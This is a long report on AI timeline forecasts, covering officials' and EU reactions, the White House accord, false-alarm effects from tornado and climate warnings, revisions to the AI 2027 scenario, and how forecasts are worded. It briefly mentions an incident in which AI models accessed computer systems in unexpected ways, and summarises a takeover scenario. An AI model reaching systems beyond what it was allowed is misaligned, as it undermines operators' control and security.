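| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, about three times the margin of error for samples of this size, and the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. Members of the public became more worried over roughly the same period, but their support for a ban on sentient AI rose by only about four points. The two questions are too different to compare directly, though, and regulation is much easier to support than a ban.

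ChatGPT probably explains much of the change among officials, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes. They asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, not about when AGI would arrive, so their survey didn't measure whether officials' timelines changed. An official could have become keener on regulation after seeing a chatbot write a convincing fake news story, without having any view on AGI. This explanation fits the policies officials favoured most, which were stricter data privacy rules (80% support) and retraining for workers (76%).

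Most officials (57%) also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so. Activity did increase at higher levels of government. Hatz and colleagues report that members of Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191, but only 14 became law, and many of the new laws dealt with specific uses such as political deepfakes.

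### The White House, from GPT-5 to the accord

A longer timeline can be useful to people who oppose regulation, because strict rules for AGI seem less urgent if it is not close. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users thought it a smaller step forward than they had been led to expect. Within days David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because several companies had models of similar ability and none was pulling far ahead. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had now been proved wrong.

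The administration's position predates the GPT-5 launch, so the launch doesn't explain it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei recalls fighting a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation without replacing it with a federal law. He opposed the attempt publicly in June, two months before GPT-5 came out. The disappointing launch gave opponents of regulation a new argument for what they already wanted, but a single model was weak evidence about when AGI would arrive.

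In autumn 2026 the same administration began asking AI companies for safety commitments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and that it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

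On 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new task force on AI, according to Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its members met the companies on 3 December to agree deadlines, which The Jerusalem Post lists in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that January date, they also aim to have independent board committees review whether they are keeping to the accord.

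No official is reported as citing a shorter timeline as the reason for any of this. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and the order of events supports that. So does one of the first new duties, which is to make sure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

The failures better explain why the White House acted than why it chose a voluntary pledge. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu writes that Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He evidently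 expects AI to be enormously powerful and sees that as a reason to press ahead.

Elections may also have influenced the companies' deadlines. In late November, Lotz reported that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. The deadlines fall just before and just after the new Congress meets in January. Having auditors in place by then could weaken the case for a stricter law, but no official has given this as a reason for the dates.

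### The European Commission and the year 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was worried about AI without knowing when advanced systems would arrive. In September 2023, she cited experts' warning about the risk of extinction from AI and proposed a global panel on the technology, modelled on the one for climate change (ANSA, 2023). Two months later, at an AI safety summit in Britain, she said she did not know how close machines that can reason were, and that some people said five years while others disagreed. She still urged governments to "act fast" (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen*).

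In a May 2025 speech at a conference on the EU's seven-year budget, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that during the last budget negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". Now, she said, "we expect this to happen already next year" (The National, 2025). The expected date had moved about 24 years closer within one budget period.

The European Commission proposed delaying part of the EU's AI Act in 2025, though we would expect it to have become stricter if shorter timelines led to caution. In July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked it to suspend parts of the Act for two years, arguing that unclear rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The Commission at first refused a general delay, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But in November it proposed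 postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring.

Von der Leyen warned about extinction before she had a date for human-level reasoning, and she gave her early date in a speech about money. Industry's worries about competitiveness explain the proposed delay much better than any forecast does. The early date may have strengthened those worries, since falling behind in AI seems worse if human-level reasoning is a year away.

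### Relying on industry's forecasts

More than 70 scientists signed an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract her forecast. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they accused her of promoting "AI hype" from technology companies. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the letter traced the forecast to remarks by Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All three run companies that gain if governments and investors expect powerful AI soon. Shrishak and Birhane's *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* (2025) reports that more than 200 people had signed by November 2025, and argues that the same speculation had entered the Commission's plan for AI investment.

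The critics are right about the incentive, since a frightening forecast can evidently help to sell shares. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for investors, set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Von der Leyen's date was also more than 20 years earlier than the median expert dates in the large surveys of 2023 and 2026.

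One reply is that a forecast can be self-interested and still roughly right. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing some research tasks that would take a skilled person days, which makes von der Leyen's statement look less reckless than it did when the scientists wrote their letter. Nobody can score her statement properly, though, because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed meaning. Company researchers also see new models months before anyone else. A government that ignored those researchers and waited for peer-reviewed evidence would be making policy for models already out of date, which is close to Amodei's complaint about Treebeard.

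A forecaster's motive is therefore a reason to check a forecast rather than reject it. At present outsiders can check very little, since companies choose which internal results to publish. OpenAI has said that the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself, and Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. If those evaluators could publish what they found, officials would have evidence about the pace of AI from people who don't profit from a short timeline. Officials would still have to interpret that evidence, and OpenAI warns that the easiest things to count, such as how much code its researchers write, are hard to translate into research progress.

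## What happens when predicted dates pass

If AI has changed little by 2030, an official who was told to expect AGI by then may ignore the next warning, even if it is correct. Researchers call this the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. The forecaster loses trust they already had, unlike when people disbelieve a date on first hearing it, as may have happened with Menon and Zhang's 2026 forecast.

### Tornado warnings

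Tornado warnings are useful for studying the effect because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn whether each was right. The US National Weather Service tracks its false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, and its probability of detection, the share of tornadoes it warned about (Trainor et al., 2015). About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, depending on the method used to calculate the local ratio. This is a serious effect, but it doesn't suggest that people had stopped heeding warnings altogether.

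Surveys give mixed results. Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such link. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the local false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the ones that fail.

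The casualty study has the advantage of measuring deaths instead of what people say they do. But places with many false alarms could differ in other ways that the statistics don't fully capture, such as how many people live in mobile homes. The effect is probably real, but it seems too small or too uneven to appear in every study.

Forecasters who wait for stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning will raise fewer false alarms, but they will also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to reach shelter. In Birmingham, Alabama, however, almost 80% of warnings were false in 2011, and the meteorologist James Spann told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that he had no doubt the high false alarm rate killed people.

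*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which people decided repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the roads froze. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and the experiment varied how often it gave a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. So including a probability in a warning may reduce the trust lost when the predicted event doesn't happen.

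These results may not carry over well to AI. Some people hear several tornado warnings a year from one official source, so they can learn how far to trust it. A person might see only a few AI forecasts reach their dates in a decade, each from someone different and using a different definition of AGI. That should weaken the effect. But sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while pausing AI development could cost billions of dollars, so people may be less forgiving of a mistaken AI forecast.

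### Climate catastrophes that didn't arrive

Predictions of climate catastrophe are more like warnings about AI, because they concern a disaster that has never happened. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 of these predictions, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 predictions had been wrong. In an announcement of the study, Fischbeck said another problem was that many of the predictions gave a date with no uncertainty.

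Rode and Fischbeck point out that people observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. A list like this was therefore almost bound to show 48 failures out of 48. Suppose 48 forecasters each correctly gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by some date. If the risks were independent, there would be a 38% chance (0.98^48) that all 48 dates would pass without a catastrophe. The failures count heavily against forecasters who claimed to be nearly certain, but hardly at all against those who gave a low probability.

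Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts had a smaller online presence if they mentioned uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did, so the most visible forecasters were often the least qualified. Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to start with less dramatic, shorter-term predictions, make them regularly and attach expert estimates of uncertainty, so that people can see how good a forecaster is before deciding whether to believe the apocalyptic prediction.

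The study didn't measure whether failed predictions made people trust climate scientists less. If they did, the loss of trust wasn't enough to stop concern from rising, at least in Australia after the bushfires.

### The argument over deadlines

A deadline gives the last date on which action will work, which may come long before any disaster. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) quotes their warning that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". When the deadline arrived in 2020, advocates had to decide what to tell people next.

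After the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a report in 2018 on limiting warming to 1.5°C, campaigners adopted a new deadline, saying that the world had 12 years left. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues that the report paved the way for this rhetoric and that the IPCC should openly challenge the deadline's credibility. Climate damage grows with each extra tonne of carbon dioxide rather than jumping at the end of 2030. Someone who took the deadline literally might decide in 2031 that scientists had exaggerated the danger, or that it was too late to act.

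In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, Wagner and Samaras call the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". The climate has no sudden threshold in 2030, but the IPCC found that emissions would have to fall by almost half by then to keep warming to 1.5°C. A government that intends to meet that goal has to act within those years. Dates also help people hold governments to account, because nobody can show that a minister has missed a target of "as soon as possible".

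In one way, a deadline makes more sense for AI, because a late safeguard may be useless. But nobody knows when the deadline is. Colbourn's deadline was 2026, the year by which he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving. If 2027 begins without AGI, his estimate may still have been reasonable, but he will have a hard time explaining that to people who only remember the year.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of what happens to a dated AI forecast. The scenario describes AI taking over all coding work and then improving itself to superintelligence during 2027. In one ending, people slow development down, and in the other, companies race ahead and AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy".

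Eli Lifland and his coauthors chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because it was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely for AGI. Their medians were later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance of bringing AGI, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they picked what seemed most likely on the big questions and then had to fill in details they thought improbable. For example, they gave the specific goals that AI adopts in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, so they never thought the complete story was likely to happen.

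AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Lifland and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave over the years for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies a shift of about 1.5 years reported later in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

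| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (before ChatGPT) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, partly because they corrected their model and partly because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. They moved the dates earlier again in April 2026 because AI was getting better at coding faster than expected. The length of software tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5 months, as they had previously assumed.

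*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) made another big revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

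### How the press and officials read the revisions

Journalists mostly noticed when the dates moved later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a syndicated *Guardian* story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The forecast for AI that codes autonomously had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the story gave 2034 for superintelligence.

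The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, objected that this story and several others compared the year originally given as most likely with newer median estimates, and treated Lifland's later dates as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half. A reader who compared superintelligence in 2027 with superintelligence in 2034 would think the forecast had slipped by seven years.

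AI 2027 is partly responsible for this confusion. The text stressed uncertainty, but the title included a year, and its authors admit they didn't report their old medians very prominently. They added a note about the medians to the opening page in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so the revisions could have mattered politically. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the scenario from the start, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus also said that AGI was never going to arrive during President Trump's second term.

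Krishnan's anger is weak evidence of a false-alarm effect. He had dismissed imminent AGI after GPT-5's launch, three months before the revision to AI 2027, so the revision gave him another argument for a view he already held.

The administration also became more worried despite the revisions, because officials who had stopped believing forecasts could still respond to a model that already existed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration began considering safety standards for new models in 2026, after earlier scrapping safety-testing requirements. It did so because Anthropic's Mythos model was good enough at hacking that officials saw a risk to national security. They even opposed Anthropic's plan to let 120 companies use it instead of about 50.

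A forecast can also miss its date because people acted on the warning. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, and governments may slow companies further. If a superhuman AI researcher then arrives in 2029, the November forecast won't have been wrong, but critics will probably count it as a second false alarm.

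### Forecasts that were too slow

AI forecasters have often made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

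| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
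| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The maths forecast, the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, was wrong by about 28 years. Todd did hardly better. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in maths, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

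Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a stake in this conclusion, although he does list his own errors. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly about right, except on some tests such as Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI mainly in 2026, and mainly its capabilities rather than its economic effects.

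In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH, a maths test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to about 2050, a correction that now looks far too small.

AI 2027 has been closer than most predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario's biggest error was predicting that AI would become a more salient issue for the public. The survey Lifland and Kokotajlo use to track this shows no increase. They wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, but Gallup's polling also suggests no increase.

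### A false alarm or a late warning

Whether to warn early depends on how much a false alarm would reduce the response to the next warning. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive either in the next five years or in the five years after. Preparing costs a government $10 billion and prevents $300 billion of damage, but only if it prepares in the right period. The government has a 50% chance of acting on a first warning.

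An adviser who thinks there is a 20% chance of early arrival can warn now or wait.

- **Waiting.** If AI arrives early (20%), the warning comes too late and is worth nothing. If it arrives later (80%), the adviser warns in time and the government acts half the time, for a net gain of $290 billion. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 × 290 = $116 billion.
- **Warning now.** If AI arrives early, the government has a 50% chance of having prepared, which contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 290 = $29 billion. If it doesn't, the government has a 50% chance of having wasted $10 billion, which subtracts 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = $4 billion. The adviser then warns again, and the government acts with some lower probability *h*, which contributes 0.8 × *h* × 290 = 232*h*. The expected value is 25 + 232*h* billion dollars.

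The adviser should warn now unless a false alarm would reduce the government's chance of acting next time from 50% to below about 39%.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of early arrival. If that chance is 5%, warning now is better only if *h* stays above 49%, so almost any loss of trust is a reason to wait, and an adviser who warns about every such risk could do real harm. If it is 50%, warning now is better as long as *h* stays above 2%, so an adviser who keeps quiet to protect their reputation is almost certainly making a mistake.

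The example understates the case for early warnings in two ways. It assumes the first preparations are useless later, but a trained safety researcher or a secure data centre would still help five years on. It also assumes the adviser will see AI coming in the second period, which the maths forecasts give little reason to expect.

### Trust in AI forecasters after a miss

No published study appears to have measured how much people trust AI forecasters before and after a predicted date passes. The evidence about AI consists of reactions to AI 2027, mostly from people who had already taken a side. The AI Futures Project still gets attention (Axios previewed its next scenario, AI 2040, in July 2026), but journalists also cover forecasters they don't trust.

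Everything else is an inference from other fields. The tornado surveys suggest that the public doesn't keep an accurate count of false alarms, and people probably pay even less attention to the record of AI forecasters. If so, a missed date would do the most damage among journalists, officials and critics, who remember it and can remind everyone else. The salt experiment suggests that giving a probability would help, but its participants saw the number every time, while most people who hear about an AI forecast see only a headline.

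Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. One group in Menon and Zhang's experiment read the forecast for 2026, and that year is nearly over without a large effect on employment. Menon and Zhang could ask all the participants how much they would trust a new forecast, and check whether the 2026 group trusts it less.

Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027, another date that is about to pass. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that the prediction would be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. It also noted that Anthropic had never made clear how likely it thought this was. A pollster could find out whether a missed prediction affects trust in Anthropic's forecasts by surveying the same people now and again next autumn.

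## How to state a forecast of AI's arrival

Some readers thought the *AI 2027* forecast had slipped by seven years because they compared its most likely year with later medians. Clearer wording could have prevented much of this confusion. Anyone stating a forecast has to decide what counts as AI's arrival, which number to give, how to describe the time left and how to express uncertainty. The wording that worries people most can leave them with a less accurate belief than other wording would.

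### What is arriving

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that every task could be automated by 2047, but that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. Both questions excluded work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and concerned what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't specific to the 2023 sample.

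In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest some possible reasons. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make full automation seem further away. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

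The 2047 date gives equal weight to 2040, from researchers who gave years, and 2057, from those who gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate. A campaigner who wanted an early date could get one by asking for years.

These forecasts are outdated, because AI has since solved the kind of maths problem that researchers expected to take decades. Comparing surveys that used the same wording is still useful. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for AI to perform all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and a change in the question can't explain that shift.

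Even a careful definition can appear in two versions. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI with a 90th-percentile professional in each mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the institute's article on the results describes a harder test, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A journalist who copied the footnote would report the panel's date for the wrong event.

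### Three scenarios and no way to choose less

A survey's answer choices can also influence a forecast. In 2025 the institute showed its panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, produce a song as good as a major record label's, and load a dishwasher in some modern homes.

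In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey's "slow" option already described a great deal of progress and that panellists couldn't choose anything slower. The label might lead them to treat that much progress as the least that could happen.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that the question asked which scenario would match *best*, so someone who expected almost no progress could still choose the slow one. Murphy added that more scenarios would have made the survey more burdensome, that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that if panellists had considered the slow scenario very ambitious, their average answer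 for it should have been higher than 28%.

Bouchard answered that nobody can detect the effect of a question's wording by testing only one version of it. This is right, because a question that pushed people towards the faster scenarios would also produce a low figure for the slow one. We can't conclude that the question was neutral just because the software part of the slow scenario looks less ambitious now. By May 2026, a model could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

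Another of Bouchard's objections led to a correction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey that asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The report at first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But experts could give that answer while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress was. One might be certain that progress would be middling and that 23% of a divided panel would call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

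For AGI, the 2026 survey asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will vote that AGI exists. This gives the institute a definite outcome to score forecasts against. However, an expert who thinks the panel will be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date for the vote than for AGI itself.

### Which number to give

A forecast covers many years, but a headline has room for one or two figures. These could be the most likely year, the median, a range such as the years between the 25% and 75% points, or a date conditional on something else, usually on AGI arriving at all.

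In the institute's 2026 results, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The dates that followed assumed that AGI does arrive before 2100, so the overall chance of AGI by each date is the stated probability multiplied by 0.8, or a fifth lower.

| AGI arrives | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
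| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The institute's heading reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the condition. On these figures, the overall chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median is about 2057, so omitting the condition makes AGI seem about seven years closer.

The error is larger for people who doubt that AGI will arrive. Someone who gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 could have the same conditional median of 2050, yet think it will probably not arrive this century. The American public's very early median dates in 2023 have a similar problem, because they exclude everyone who answered "never".

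Readers would learn even less from the most likely year. Between 2039 and 2050 the overall chance rises by 20 percentage points, an average of less than two points a year. If the most likely year falls in that period, it might have only a 2% or 3% chance of being right.

Multiplying one group median by another is only approximate, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three experts give these answers:

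| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Second expert | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third expert | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the experts' overall forecasts is 47.5%. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by calculating each expert's overall forecast first and then taking the median.

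Other ways of combining forecasts also require judgement. Analysts of the AI researchers' survey have to decide how to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

A group's range can show how unsure a typical expert is or how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts. The institute's wording suggests that 2039 and 2065 are the median expert's own 25% and 75% points. If so, that range leaves out the disagreement, and readers will think the experts are closer to a consensus than they are.

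### "By 2030" or "within four years"

People react differently to a calendar date and a delay, even when both describe the same moment. Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, asked students in London to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as £370 in four months or £450 in 13 months. Students chose the larger, later sum 59% of the time when the options gave calendar dates, 27% when they gave delays in months, and 19% when they gave delays in weeks. The difference was just as large in another experiment, where two participants would actually receive the money they had chosen (65% with dates and 22% with delays).

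One explanation is that a date makes the wait seem shorter. In Bröder and Krauß's *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (2026), people had a few seconds to decide which of two periods was shorter, for example "21 days" or "January 29". When they saw a period's end date instead of the number of days, they judged it about 17% shorter in the first experiment and 7% shorter in the second. The second figure is more reliable because the two periods in that experiment differed by up to 45% instead of 15%, and the researchers checked whether people simply liked to pick the date.

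In experiments, environmental threats felt closer when people read how much time was left (e.g. "water shortage within 20 years") than when they read a date (e.g. "water shortage by 2040"). *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) found this in four online studies and a field experiment. This is the opposite of what the evidence above suggests, which is that "by 2030" should feel nearer than "in four years". News articles on climate change mostly use dates.

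London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* reports that an article had a 25% higher engagement rate when it gave the time left instead of a date. For instance, if 4% of readers clicked on the version with a date, 5% would click on the other. People were also more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when they read how much time it had left. The proposed explanation, described in King's College London's *Is that the time?*, is that this wording makes people feel that time is counting down.

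Perhaps the results differ because the students wanted the money, while nobody wants a water shortage. A delay draws attention to the wait for something good, and to how little time remains before something bad. Bröder and Krauß's periods were also all shorter than a year, whereas a reader who sees "2046" has to subtract to work out how far away it is, and may not bother.

"Within four years" would probably worry people more than "by 2030", because a warning about AI is much more like a warning about water than an offer of money. Someone who looks forward to AGI might react more like the students and feel that four years is a long wait.

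A forecast stated only as a delay goes out of date. If a newspaper quotes a 2026 forecast of "within four years" in 2028, readers will think it means 2032. Giving both the date and the delay, as in "by 2030, four years from now", avoids this. When Read and colleagues showed students both, 21% of choices were for the later sum, almost the same as with the delay alone (19%) and far fewer than with the date alone (40%). Adding the date should therefore keep a forecast accurate without much changing how near it feels.

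### Every day, every year and over 30 years

Describing a risk by the day rather than by the year can make people think it more likely and worry about it more, even when the message gives no numbers. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, had 46 students read about glandular fever. Some read that a significant number of people face its risks every day, while others read "every year" instead. The "every day" group put their own chance of catching it at 22% on average, and the "every year" group at 5%. The "every day" group was also more concerned, at 2.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8.

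The "every day" group also thought they were about as likely to catch the illness as their best friend or an average student. People usually think bad things are more likely to happen to others, so this wording may make it harder for them to assume that a risk is someone else's problem. In a later experiment, the effect reversed when the message was about avoiding an illness, because "every day" then made safety seem close.

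Chandran and Menon explain their results with construal level theory, whose central claim has since held up poorly in large replications. The experiment had only 46 students, so it may also have exaggerated the effect. Including death counts could reverse the effect, because 36,500 deaths a year may sound worse than 100 a day.

AGI arrives only once, so "every day" doesn't suit it, but a communicator can give either the yearly chance or the total chance over a longer period. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. Both figures are correct, but only the 1% sounds negligible. Similarly, the 2026 panel's 40% chance of AGI by 2050 is equivalent to a constant chance of about 2% a year.

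The total is more useful to someone planning for the whole period, such as a parent or an official who writes pension policy, while the yearly figure is more useful for deciding whether a safeguard can wait another year. A yearly figure for AI also needs a warning that the chance could rise as systems improve or fall if safety research succeeds.

There is little evidence about how people react to yearly versus cumulative chances. The closest result is from an experiment on cancer-causing arsenic in drinking water, whose abstract is quoted on the website Daily Speculations. Researchers described the risk to 705 homeowners as odds, and told some of them how often to expect a death. For a small town, this could be as rarely as once in 3,500 years, and the added information made people feel less threatened. It made no difference for a city, where deaths would be more frequent. The experiment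 didn't compare yearly with cumulative chances, but it suggests that a long interval can make a risk seem easy to ignore.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Forecasters may leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found this fear mostly unjustified when the uncertainty was given as numbers. Participants read short texts about figures such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single estimate, some also saw a range, and others read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

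The table combines four experiments with 4,249 people in total. Each figure is the change compared with giving a single estimate.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a range | −0.15 SD | −0.03 SD |
| Adding a vague caveat | −0.55 SD | −0.21 SD |

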